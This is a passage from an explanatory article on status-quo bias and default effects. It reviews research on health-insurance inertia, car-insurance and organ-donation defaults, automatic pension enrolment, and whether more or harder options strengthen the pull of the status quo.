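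An extra CHF 1,000 in possible savings raised the chance of switching by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the switching rate leveled off at about 10% however much people stood to gain. The low-income Medicare members responded less to savings. Switching became rarer with age among existing members, while among newcomers it was about the same at every age up to 80. Liu and Zou conclude that years of leaving the choice alone, more than old age, make people passive. Newcomers lost about CHF 260 a year on average through poor choices, and this loss did not fall over four years.

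### What happens to prices

Customers who stay put also affect what insurers charge. In theory, insurers will raise prices for existing customers and introduce cheaper plans to attract new ones, as the economist Keith Ericson argues in a study of Part D (abstract reprinted in Sokol, *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing*). Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017) estimate in *The impact of consumer inattention on insurer pricing* that the average Part D customer would save $1,050 over three years if everyone paid attention. Much of that saving would come from insurers lowering their premiums, so one person who starts paying attention can't expect to gain as much.

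More switching can also raise some premiums. Healthy people who stay in comprehensive insurance they don't need pay more in premiums than they cost, which keeps the plan affordable for people who are ill. Handel found that prompting everyone to choose better could leave the insurance market worse off overall, because healthy people would leave the comprehensive plan. Liu and Zou estimate that people in Switzerland would save about CHF 2.3 billion a year by choosing better deductibles. This figure includes mistakes in people's first choices as well as those that persisted through inertia. If people made these better choices, insurers would have to raise the base premium by 3–4%, so those who already have the right deductible would pay more.

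## Car insurance and organ donation: the same choice with a different default

The Medicare members who lost their free plans ended up in new plans if they did nothing. Governments sometimes test the effect of such a default by accident, when neighboring states offer the same options and differ only in what happens to people who do nothing.

### The right to sue

New Jersey and Pennsylvania both wanted to lower the cost of car insurance, which fraud had helped to raise. Johnson and Goldstein (2004) explain in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* that each state let drivers choose between two policies. The expensive one included the right to sue for pain and suffering after an accident. The cheap one removed that right but still covered medical costs. In theory, honest drivers would choose the cheap policy because they had less use for the right to sue, and dishonest drivers would be left to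 pay for the expensive one.

New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid extra for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they asked for the cheaper policy. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1993 study by the behavioral scientist Eric Johnson and co-authors in which 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept the full right to sue and only 20% of New Jersey drivers paid for it. The default effect was 55 percentage points (Cohen's h = 1.17). Johnson and Goldstein give slightly different figures, 70% and 21%, a gap of 49 points.

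Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, so Johnson and co-authors also ran an experiment. They asked one group to choose under New Jersey's terms and another under Pennsylvania's. When the full right to sue was the default, 53% chose it, compared with 23% when it was not, a gap of 30 points (h = 0.63). When Kahneman and colleagues described this experiment in 1991, Pennsylvania's law was so new that they could only report the prediction that more drivers would keep the right to sue there than in New Jersey. More drivers did, and the gap between the states was much larger than the gap in the experiment.

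One likely reason is that everyone in the experiment had to answer, while real drivers could ignore the insurer's letter or put off the form. The experiment is therefore the better guide to how a default affects people who are thinking about the question.

Even the experiment varied more than the default. Under Pennsylvania's terms, people who switched saved money by giving up a right, while under New Jersey's they paid more to gain one. Loss aversion would make people reluctant to do either. Whatever the cause, the policy a driver held was a poor guide to whether they were honest, because many drivers simply had their state's default.

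### Good and bad electricity

Drivers may also have become attached to the policy they already had. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, looked for this kind of attachment in a survey of about 1,500 electricity customers, where there was a status quo but no default. Some households had much more reliable service than others. Everyone considered six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was labeled the status quo. The researchers told respondents their answers would help determine company policy.

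Among households with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their own service first, and only 5.7% preferred the unreliable service at 30% lower rates. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their own first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service at 30% higher rates. So about 60% of households chose the reliable service if they already had it, compared with about 6% if they did not (h = 1.29).

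Households were not randomly assigned to good or bad service, but Kahneman and colleagues report that the groups differed little in income and electricity use. They concede that people with frequent outages might have learned to cope with them or come to enjoy candlelit dinners. If so, some of the gap reflects real preferences formed through experience.

The result makes it hard for a company to use such surveys to decide how much to spend on reliability. It would conclude that hardly anyone would pay for better service if it surveyed only customers with poor service, and that hardly anyone would accept worse service, even at a large discount, if it surveyed only those with good service.

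### Who counts as a donor

A country that transplants organs needs a rule for people who die without saying whether they wanted to donate. Under an opt-in rule, people are donors only if they register, while under an opt-out rule, also called presumed consent, they are donors unless they object.

Johnson and Goldstein tested the two rules in an online experiment with 161 people, first published in 2003. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors by default, and could confirm or change that status. A second group read the same story, except that people were donors by default. A third group had to choose without a default. Changing status took one mouse click.

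| Version | Chose to be donors |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42% |
| Opt-out | 82% |
| Forced choice | 79% |

The default effect was 40 points (h = 0.86), and almost all of it came from the opt-in rule, which reduced donation. The opt-out rule raised donation only 3 points above the forced choice, which is not a significant difference. The equations that Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to their questionnaire predict that an option with a neutral share of 79% will get 83% when it is the status quo and 66% when it is an alternative to the status quo. The opt-out result is almost exactly as predicted, but the opt-in result is 24 points lower than predicted, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance even with groups of about 54.

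Johnson and Goldstein think people may keep the default because of loss aversion, and also because they want to follow a recommendation or avoid the effort and stress of deciding. People in their research often said that being a donor would be satisfying, but they also mentioned the thought of their body no longer being intact. Switching from the default took only one click, so physical effort can't explain the result.

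The experiment also suggests that a forced choice would register almost as many donors as an opt-out rule. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the same conjecture in 2008 and argued for requiring everyone to choose. But the experiment may understate how many people would refuse to choose, because people who volunteer for online studies are used to answering questions. When Virginia made people choose, more than 24% refused to state a preference.

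### What a 99.98% consent rate means

Johnson and Goldstein then compared donor rates in European countries, counting people who had registered in opt-in countries and people who had not objected in opt-out countries. In the four opt-in countries, the rates ran from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries, they ran from 86% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. Germany, an opt-in country that has much in common with Austria, was at 12%. The Dutch government had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, without changing the rate.

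Austria's figure means that 2 people in 10,000 had objected to donating. It includes everyone who had never heard of the rule or never got around to objecting. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioral economist Dan Ariely misreading the chart as the percentage of people who are willing to donate.

A simple model shows who these people are. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, take it from earlier work by Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay. Let v be the value that a person places on being a donor, which is negative for people who would rather not be one. Let c be the cost of declaring a wish, in the same units. Under an opt-in rule, only people with v greater than c register. Under an opt-out rule, only people with v below −c object. Everyone in between stays silent, so the default decides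 for them:

default effect = share of people with v between −c and c

The effect is therefore large when declaring is a lot of trouble or when few people feel strongly. In the online experiment, declaring took only one click, yet the effect was 40 percentage points. To explain this, either c must also include the discomfort of thinking about one's own death, or the default must change how people value being a donor, which the model does not allow.

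Felder and Abbasi cite a German survey in which 17% of people wanted to donate but had never formally said so. An opt-in rule misses these people, while an opt-out rule counts them correctly but also counts mild objectors who stay silent as donors. In the online experiment, 79% were willing to donate when asked directly but only 42% chose to be donors under an opt-in rule, which suggests that the rule misses 37 of every 100 people.

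### From the register to the transplant

Opt-out countries have slightly more organ donors than opt-in countries, though they would have about six times as many if every recorded consent were equally likely to lead to a donation. Johnson and Goldstein used data for 1991 to 2001 and adjusted for education, religion and the countries' ability to carry out transplants. They estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in rules and 16.4 under opt-out rules. Gimbel and colleagues found a larger difference, 10.8 against 16.9, but they looked at a single year and included more of Eastern Europe, where many countries had very low rates.

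The table shows that the difference between defaults is smaller for transplants than for recorded choices. The consent rates are simple averages of the countries in Johnson and Goldstein's comparison, and the transplant figures are Felder and Abbasi's averages for 26 countries from 2002 to 2022.

| What is counted | Opt-in | Opt-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted as consenting | 15% | 98% | More than six times as many |
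| Deceased donors per million | 14.1 | 16.4 | 16% more |
| Organs transplanted from deceased donors, per million | 49.4 | 56.3 | 14% more |
| Organs transplanted from all donors, per million | 62.4 | 62.4 | None |

Most of the difference disappears because in many countries doctors ask the family after a death. Relatives can refuse even if the person never objected, and under an opt-in rule they can often agree on behalf of someone who never registered. So the lack of a registration in Denmark or an objection in Austria does not determine whether someone becomes a donor. Felder and Abbasi think that families generally go along with the legal default, while Johnson and Goldstein list family objections among the main obstacles.

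Transplants also depend on hospitals. Doctors may hesitate to rely on presumed consent, and an organ can be used only if there is a matching patient and a team to transplant it. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the health care needed to obtain and transplant organs.

A default can therefore change the recorded choice a great deal but the final outcome only a little. How much of the effect is lost depends on how many other people have a say between the choice and the outcome. In car insurance nobody does, because a driver recorded as having the cheap policy has given up the right to sue. A default pension contribution also comes straight out of a worker's pay. For organs, the consent rate measures how people respond to a form, and only a count of donors or transplants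 can show whether the rule saves lives.

### Countries that changed their rule

Even the 14% difference in transplants from deceased donors may not be due to the default. In Felder and Abbasi's data, 10 of the 16 opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, and Catholic countries tend to have more deceased donors. After adjusting for religion and health spending, Felder and Abbasi still find about 9 more transplants per million under opt-out rules, but such adjustments can't account for every difference between countries like Spain and Denmark.

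Countries that switch from one rule to the other allow a better comparison. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared the change in donor rates in six countries that moved to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with the change in 18 that kept opt-in throughout. If the rate rose by 5 per million in a country that switched and by 3 in countries that did not, the estimated effect of switching would be 2. The table gives their estimates in donors per million people per year, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

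| Country | Date of switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

On average, switching to presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors by 7%, which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −0.70 to 3.12, so it includes the rise of 2.3 that Johnson and Goldstein's comparison implies. The data are consistent with no effect or a modest one, but not with an effect as large as the gap in consent rates. All six countries let families override presumed consent when they first switched, so the results provide little evidence about a stricter rule.

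The estimated fall in living donors, who mostly give a kidney to a relative, is larger, at 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues think that people under an opt-out rule believe the shortage is over. In their survey of 435 people in Germany and Austria, Austrians were less willing to give an organ to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close relative. Güntürkün and colleagues also note that altruistic donations made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20. Losing all of those would have reduced the total by 10%, which is much less than the estimated fall.

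Felder and Abbasi offer an explanation that does apply to relatives, which is that people have less reason to give a kidney to a sister who is likely to get one from the waiting list. They estimate that the smaller supply of kidneys from deceased donors accounts for half of the higher rate of living donation in opt-in countries. Their explanation can't account for the English and Scottish results, though, because deceased donation did not rise there after the switch.

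The pandemic is a more likely cause of at least part of the fall in living donors. The three countries where the fall is statistically clear all switched to opt-out in 2020 or 2021, when hospitals were postponing operations that could wait. Comparing them with countries that kept an opt-in rule removes the pandemic's effect only if the pandemic disrupted transplants equally everywhere. The estimates for Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, which switched earlier, are also negative, but their confidence intervals include no change.

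## Automatic enrolment in pension plans

American employers often provide a 401(k), a retirement plan that pays part of an employee's wages into an investment account. The employee chooses what share of pay to save, called the contribution rate, and which funds to invest in. Many employers add a matching payment. In the 1990s, employees usually weren't enrolled unless they signed up.

On April 1, 1998, a large health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling all new employees in its pension plan. Unless they opted out or chose something else, 3% of their pay went into a money market fund, a very safe, low-return investment. The employer match, the menu of nine funds and the maximum contribution rate of 15% stayed the same.

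Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it. Both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months when the researchers first looked at their savings. But the earlier group had been able to join the plan for only three months, because the company used to make people wait a year, so the table also shows that group a year later. The last row is the product of the first two.

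| | Hired in the year before | The same group a year later | Hired in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share contributing | 37% | 49% | 86% |
| Average rate among contributors | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Average rate among all employees | 2.7% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

Among employees with the same length of service, automatic enrollment raised participation by 49 percentage points (Cohen's h = 1.06). The increase was largest among low earners. Participation rose from 13% to 80% among employees paid less than $20,000, and from 68% to 94% among those paid $80,000 or more.

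The default also influenced how much people saved and where they invested. Among new employees, 61% kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had picked. Some new employees would have saved more under the old rules. If automatic enrolment had only added people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of new employees would have been saving 3% (the 48.5% it added plus the 4.4% who would have picked that rate anyway). The actual figure was 65%, so about 12% were saving 3% when they would otherwise have chosen another rate, usually a higher one.

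That is why the last row of the table rises much less than the first. Average saving went up by about one percentage point of pay when the groups were compared at the same length of service, and a year later the earlier group was saving almost as much as the later one.

### Putting off the decision

Joining a 401(k) takes some thought, and people who intend to join may keep putting it off. Economists explain this with present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate effort and benefits. Suppose that changing a contribution rate takes effort worth 10 units and brings a later benefit worth 20, and that a person counts anything in the future at 70% of its value. Making the change today is worth 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4, while making it tomorrow is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the effort is then also in the future. The person therefore waits, and faces the same calculation the next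 day.

Madrian and Shea think participation was low under the old rules mainly because people put off joining. Among people hired before the change, participation rose from 49% in the newest group to about 80% after ten years, so many who had not joined seem to have wanted to. Under automatic enrolment, 15% opted out in their first month and hardly anyone did later. If many had stayed in only because they were putting off leaving, participation should have kept falling.

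In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested explanations for the default effect with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The company opened a savings account for each employee. A lottery set the default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary and the company's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of savings. Employees could choose any contribution rate from 0% to 10% by calling, visiting or texting the human resources department. The account was less of a commitment than a pension because employees could withdraw their savings at any time, though they lost the match if they did so in the first six months.

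After two months, 28% of those with the 0% default were saving, compared with 68% of those with the 5% default (h = 0.82).

| Match | Saving with 0% default | Saving with 5% default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

A 5% default with no match therefore did nearly as much for participation as a 50% match with no default.

The researchers sent text message reminders to some employees, and 6 of 224 (3%) changed their rate. They offered others a phone call with someone who could explain the account and calculate what different rates would bring in. Of the 469 people offered the call, 54 (12%) changed their rate, nearly all of them upward, and 47 of the 54 had asked for help with the calculations. If people had only been forgetting, the text messages should have worked better, so the effort of working out a rate seems to have been the obstacle. However,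 those who asked for help may already have been planning to change their rate, and most people offered the call kept theirs.

Blumenstock and colleagues also measured present bias by having employees choose between sums of money at different dates. Employees with strong present bias (the tenth percentile) were 9 percentage points more likely to stay at their default than those with little or none (the ninetieth). The difference supports the procrastination account, but the measure explains only about 1% of the variation in who stayed, and many employees without present bias also kept their default.

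Requiring an answer is the most direct remedy for procrastination. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a firm that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k). Many more joined than when the firm waited for them to sign up. The Afghan experiment ended with a similar step. After six months, Roshan stopped the match and asked every employee to say yes or no to further saving. Among those who had started at 0% with no match, 34% said yes, though only 1 of 161 had signed up in the first two pay periods. Hearing about the account for six months may have persuaded some of them, but probably not a third. As with the organ donors who had to choose, many more people were willing than had signed up under the opt-in rule.

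### Taking the default as advice

Employees may also assume that the company picked 3% and the money market fund because they are good choices. Madrian and Shea tested this with people hired before April 1998, who never had a default and had to choose their own funds. Among them, those who joined the plan after the company started enrolling new hires in the money market fund were much more likely to put all their money there than those who had joined earlier. Inertia cannot explain this difference, since none of them had a default to stick with. The late joiners may have been more cautious to begin with, but it seems more likely that they took the default for new hires as advice.

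In the Afghan experiment, employees had little reason to read the default as advice, because Roshan's staff told them that chance would decide it. In a later survey, 75% agreed that chance had also decided their match, while 14% disagreed and 11% were unsure. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose to save 5%, and more would have done so if they had read it as a recommendation. The default still raised participation by 40 percentage points, so a default can have a large effect on whether people save even when they don't take it as advice. Advice probably matters more in the choice of funds, where a newcomer who doesn't know what a stable value fund is has good reason to copy the company.

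### Starting from the default rate

The default rate could also work as an anchor, as the old water allocation may have done in the 1988 questionnaire. Madrian and Shea found that about 31% of automatically enrolled employees who had changed something about their plan still put all their contributions in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of people hired in the year before automatic enrolment. They attribute this about equally to anchoring and implied advice.

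But this group includes people who raised their contribution rate and never changed the fund. Their keeping the default fund is no evidence that the default influenced the rate they chose. The new rates that people picked are not close to 3%, as they should be if the default had anchored their choices. Among enrolled employees who left 3%, about 8% chose a rate of 4% or 5%, compared with about 14% of contributors hired the year before who had picked something other than 3%. Many of the enrolled employees who left 3% went to 6%, where the match stops, or to the maximum of 15%.

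Among the Afghan employees offered a 50% match, the great majority of those who started saving also went straight from 0% to the maximum of 10%, and only one person moved to 5%. People who leave a default presumably want something very different, so the default may still have a weaker effect on the rest. But in Bernecker's study, phone digits shifted how much people wanted to spend on the arts because they had no idea what a sensible figure was. A pension plan gives people other reference points, such as the match limit and the maximum.

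### Setting the rate higher or lower

A low default contribution rate can reduce people's savings. Madrian and Shea simulated 20 years of saving, assuming that nobody ever left the default. By the fourth year the average balance was lower than it would have been under the old opt-in rules, and after 20 years the median balance was about $48,000, compared with $113,000 under opt-in. People near the bottom of the savings distribution, who would have joined late or not at all under opt-in, had higher balances under automatic enrolment until about the eighteenth year. The assumption is too pessimistic, because the share of participants at the default fell from 92% at the start of employment to 57% after 15 months.

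British evidence suggests that companies can raise the default contribution rate, at least up to a point, without more people opting out. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant increase in opting out when Britain's minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income. However, the employer's part, which people lose by opting out, rose from 1% to 3% over the same period, so staying in also became more attractive.

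Comparing American firms with different defaults is less informative, because firms that set a high rate tend to have employees who already save a lot. At one firm that Choi and colleagues studied, a 2% default raised the share of employees contributing by 72 percentage points, but raised total contributions by only 1.6% of pay. At another, a 4% default raised the share by 30 points and total contributions by 2.9% of pay. A third firm, with a 5% default, had the smallest increase after a year because its employees had already been saving a lot.

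Some employers enrol employees at a low contribution rate and raise it by one percentage point each year unless the employee objects. Early research suggested that about 85% of people would accept this, but that figure mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see whether each increase took effect, 43% of employees received the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The figures are 54%, 48% and 39% if employees who had already reached the plan's ceiling are excluded. The investment company Vanguard reports acceptance of 60% to 63% in the plans it runs.

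### After the first year

Most early studies measured enrollment soon after people were hired. In a review of this research, Laibson, Madrian and Choi found that automatic enrollment raises participation by 26 to 91 percentage points. To find out how much of the extra saving lasts, Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic contribution increases or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

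People stay in jobs for different lengths of time, so the researchers converted each person's savings into a single constant rate. This is the share of pay that the person would have had to save, with no match and no withdrawals, to end up with the same balance. Suppose an employee saves 3% of pay with a full match, which vests (becomes the employee's to keep) after three years. The employee leaves after two years, loses the match and takes out 42% of the savings in cash. The remaining savings equal a constant rate of 0.58 × 3% = 1.74%. An employee who stayed long enough to keep the match and withdrew nothing would have a rate of 6%.

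The table shows how the estimated effect, as a percentage of pay, shrinks as each row adds another factor to the calculation.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrollment (4 firms) | Automatic increases added to it (2 firms) | Both at once (3 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year choices, continued | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Choices over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Match lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
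| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The effect of automatic enrollment alone falls by 72%. The remaining effect is still clearly above zero and equals about a fifth of what employees without automatic enrollment saved.

The drop in the second row is mostly due to people who were not enrolled automatically, who raised their contribution rates faster than those who were. Neither group was very passive in the long run. At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month.

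Withdrawals account for more than half of the total drop. Between 43% and 90% of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years, and those who left took an average of 42% of their balance in cash. The default adds to withdrawals by creating many small accounts. Employers can close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the owners a check, and about 95% of the money in such accounts left the retirement system. The owners still received this money, usually less tax and a 10% penalty, and some of it may have helped them between jobs.

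Nine firms are a small sample, and the adjusted effect of automatic enrollment ranged from 0.08% of pay at one firm to 1.37% at another. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way in every later job and that each job's plan has the same rules. Other data are consistent with the result, however. The plan administrator Alight found that 40% of departing workers among its more than two million participants cashed out their whole account.

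### Saving later instead

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used records from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrollment raised saving after 12 months, as in earlier studies, but by 36 months the average gain was modest, though inequality in savings had fallen. In the 2019 draft of the paper, the model predicted almost no lasting effect on wealth except among people with the lowest lifetime earnings.

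Workers who were not enrolled automatically continue to catch up on saving in their next job. Choukhmane found that when the next employer required people to sign up, those previously enrolled automatically were less likely to save than those who had not been. There was no such difference when the next employer enrolled people automatically.

Choukhmane estimates the cost of switching away from a pension default at about $250, while earlier studies put it in the thousands of dollars. A worker on $40,000 who ignores a 50% match on the first 6% of pay gives up $1,200 a year, which seems to imply a strong dislike of filling in the form. Choukhmane's estimate is lower because someone who doesn't save this year can save more later, and a match that hasn't vested is worth little to a new employee who may soon leave. Handel's estimate for health plans, $2,032, is much higher, but a person can't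 make up for last year's expensive insurance by buying cheaper insurance next year.

People may finance some of the extra saving with debt, as Reuter notes in a review of research on American retirement plans. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by John Beshears and co-authors that higher unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment creates, although the same people were less likely to get into financial distress.

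A default can also affect saving after it is removed. When Roshan later asked every employee to choose whether to save, 50% of those who had started at 5% said yes, compared with 40% of those who had started at 0%. The employees who had started at 5% also had larger balances in the account two years after the experiment began. They were more likely to say afterwards that they could afford to save, so some had apparently learned this by saving.

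Since the start of 2025, American law has required most 401(k) plans set up after December 29, 2022 to enroll employees automatically and raise their contribution rates over time. As more employers do this, fewer people will move from a plan that enrolls them to one that waits for them to sign up. Choi and colleagues already assumed that every later employer has the same rules when they estimated the effect of both measures together at 0.81% of pay. To increase the effect of automatic enrollment, they suggest making it harder to withdraw savings when leaving a job and letting people carry their contribution rate to the next one.

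## How the number and difficulty of options change the bias

Having many options may make people more likely to keep what they already have, because keeping it lets them avoid choosing. Choice overload is the difficulty of choosing when there are many options or much information about them. Swiss adults pick one of six health-insurance deductibles, while new employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied could combine nine funds with any contribution rate up to 15%. Real choices like these differ in too many other ways to show whether choice overload strengthens status-quo bias, so researchers have run experiments that keep the status quo fixed and add options around it.

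These experiments don't need a neutral version. Suppose a student has a mug and would swap it for chocolate. If the experimenter also offers a pen, the student may take the pen instead, but has no ordinary reason to keep the mug. A larger menu should therefore lower the share of students who keep the mug or leave it unchanged. If the share rises, ordinary preferences can't explain it. A fall proves little, because the status quo loses share as the menu grows even under the constant bias that fits the 1988 questionnaire.

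The number of options and the difficulty of comparing them can vary separately. Twenty savings accounts that differ only in interest rate are easier to compare than two jobs, one with better pay and the other in a better location.

### One bargain or two

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, asked people to imagine they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait until they had learned more. When it also offered a better Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait. Adding a second good offer cut the share who would buy anything from 66% to 54%.

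In another version, the second player was an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105. There were still two players to choose from, but the Sony was clearly the better buy, and only 24% would wait. In this experiment, people put off the decision because the two offers were hard to choose between, not because there were two of them.

Waiting could also have been sensible, since someone who sees two bargains in one window may conclude that good prices are common and there is no hurry. A bigger problem is that the effect may not be reliable. Another team reexamined the published data and ran 40 large replications of this and similar experiments, with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that their results cast doubt on the earlier findings and that nobody has yet established when conflict between options makes people put off a choice.

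### Three trials with the same patient

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, used a mailed case to ask 287 family physicians in Ontario whether they would start a new drug for a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. When one drug was available, 72% prescribed it. When a similar second drug was also available, only 53% prescribed either, a difference of 19 percentage points (Cohen's h = 0.40). Roughly a quarter of the doctors who would have prescribed the single drug seem to have prescribed neither when they had to choose between two.

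According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, Ontario legislators were more likely to close no hospital when they had two candidates for closure instead of one. Only 41 legislators took part, about a third of those invited, so this result is weak on its own. Adding a third patient also changed the choices of a group of 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons who were deciding which patient should have an artery operation first. No patient was the status quo, which suggests that an extra option can help whichever option stands out from the rest.

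Two later teams described a similar patient to other doctors. Roswarski and Murray surveyed 192 physicians in Indiana (*Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, 2006). Altinger, Maher and colleagues ran an online trial with 402 primary care physicians in the United States (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, 2025).

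| Trial | Prescribed a new drug, one available | Prescribed a new drug, two available | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% | −19 |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 56.0% | +1.5 |
| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% | +10 |

The disagreement is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 11 points either way for the earliest result and 9 for the latest, so the ranges do not overlap.

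Altinger and colleagues tested a second case, in which a patient with back pain asks for more of an opioid painkiller and an alert on the doctor's screen suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. With one alternative, 30.5% of the doctors switched. With two, three and four alternatives, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2% switched. Doctors who picked at random would have switched 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% of the time, so careless clicking doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that doctors sorted the drugs into opioids and anti-inflammatories, and may have taken several drugs of one kind as a recommendation.

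In the trial, women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more, a gap that random assignment should produce less than once in a thousand trials. The trial's statistics do not account for this gap, so if men and women prescribe differently, part of the result is due to that.

Doctors now know better how to treat an arthritic hip, and this change, which Altinger and colleagues mention, is a more likely explanation for the conflict than the similarity of the drugs. Altinger and colleagues chose drugs with similar benefits and risks, specified the doses, and told doctors to assume that costs were equal, but the two drugs in the 1995 study were also similar.

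Roswarski and Murray also favor expertise as the explanation. Among doctors who did not supervise medical students, the share who put off prescribing rose from 33% with one drug to 63% with two (p = .04). Among those who did, it fell from 49% to 37%, which is not significant. They argue that teaching makes doctors reason more carefully. But they found no effect in the whole sample, and also examined experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education. With that many subgroups, one result at p = .04 is weak evidence.

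### Two lotteries or twenty

The best-known evidence that the number of options matters comes from a supermarket experiment in which psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers bought jam after seeing the smaller display. Those who saw 24 jams and bought none may have stuck with the status quo of going without, but 24 jams were also harder to compare than 6.

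Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, separated the two in an experiment at New York University. Participants first chose one of three lotteries. Nearly everyone chose the same one, because the other two were worth less than half as much on average. That lottery became the status quo and appeared at the top of the next screen, where participants could keep it or switch to another. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random for each participant and played the chosen lottery for cash. Participants earned $12 on average.

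In one round, people could keep the status quo or switch to a single alternative. For example, people who held a lottery with a 70% chance of $13 and a 30% chance of $1 could switch to one with a 20% chance of $20 and an 80% chance of $4. In another round, the same two lotteries appeared with 18 others, each plainly worse than at least one of the original two. The added lotteries gave people no new reason to hesitate between the original two, but they made the alternative harder to find.

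| What people did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice from both menus | 39 | 59% |
| Left the status quo with 2 options but kept it with 20 | 19 | 29% |
| Kept the status quo with 2 options but left it with 20 | 4 | 6% |
| Chose one of the 18 worse lotteries | 4 | 6% |

If people had switched at random, about as many should have moved toward the status quo as away from it. A split as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. At most 62 of the 66 people rejected the status quo when there was one alternative, so at least 31% of those who rejected it went back to it when there were more. This is the clearest evidence that the number of options alone can strengthen status-quo bias, although it comes from a small group of students making a single kind of choice.

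In *Status Quo Bias and the Number of Alternatives*, Kempf and Ruenzi (2005) found strong status-quo bias among investors in American equity funds, and more of it in market segments with more funds. This matches the direction of the effect in the lottery experiment, but here investors were not randomly assigned to segments, and crowded segments may attract people who watch their money less closely. Investors may also stay because of the fees and taxes on selling, so the result is better evidence of inertia than of bias.

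### Hard judgments and unknown odds

Other experiments keep the number of options at two and change only the difficulty. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2010, people judged whether a ball on a screen had landed in or out, as a tennis line judge does. On each trial the computer marked one answer as the default. People accepted it by keeping a key pressed and rejected it by moving to another key. They leaned toward the default on hard trials but not on easy ones, and they made more errors when they accepted the default. The subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain that is involved in holding back movements, was more active when people rejected the default on a hard trial.

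Because there was a right answer, the experimenters could show that favoring the default was a mistake rather than a matter of taste. They could not separate status-quo bias from omission bias, because accepting the default meant doing nothing new.

The result also doesn't prove that difficulty makes the pull of the default stronger. Suppose people get a noisy impression of where the ball landed and always add the same small bonus to the default, worth 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, and that the default is right half the time. On an easy trial, with the ball two standard deviations from the line, they would accept the default 52% of the time. On a hard trial, with the ball 0.3 standard deviations away, they would accept it 61% of the time. The bonus is the same on both trials, but it changes the answer only when the evidence is weak. For the same reason, a mild bias can have a large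 effect on people with no clear preference even if it hardly affects people who know what they want.

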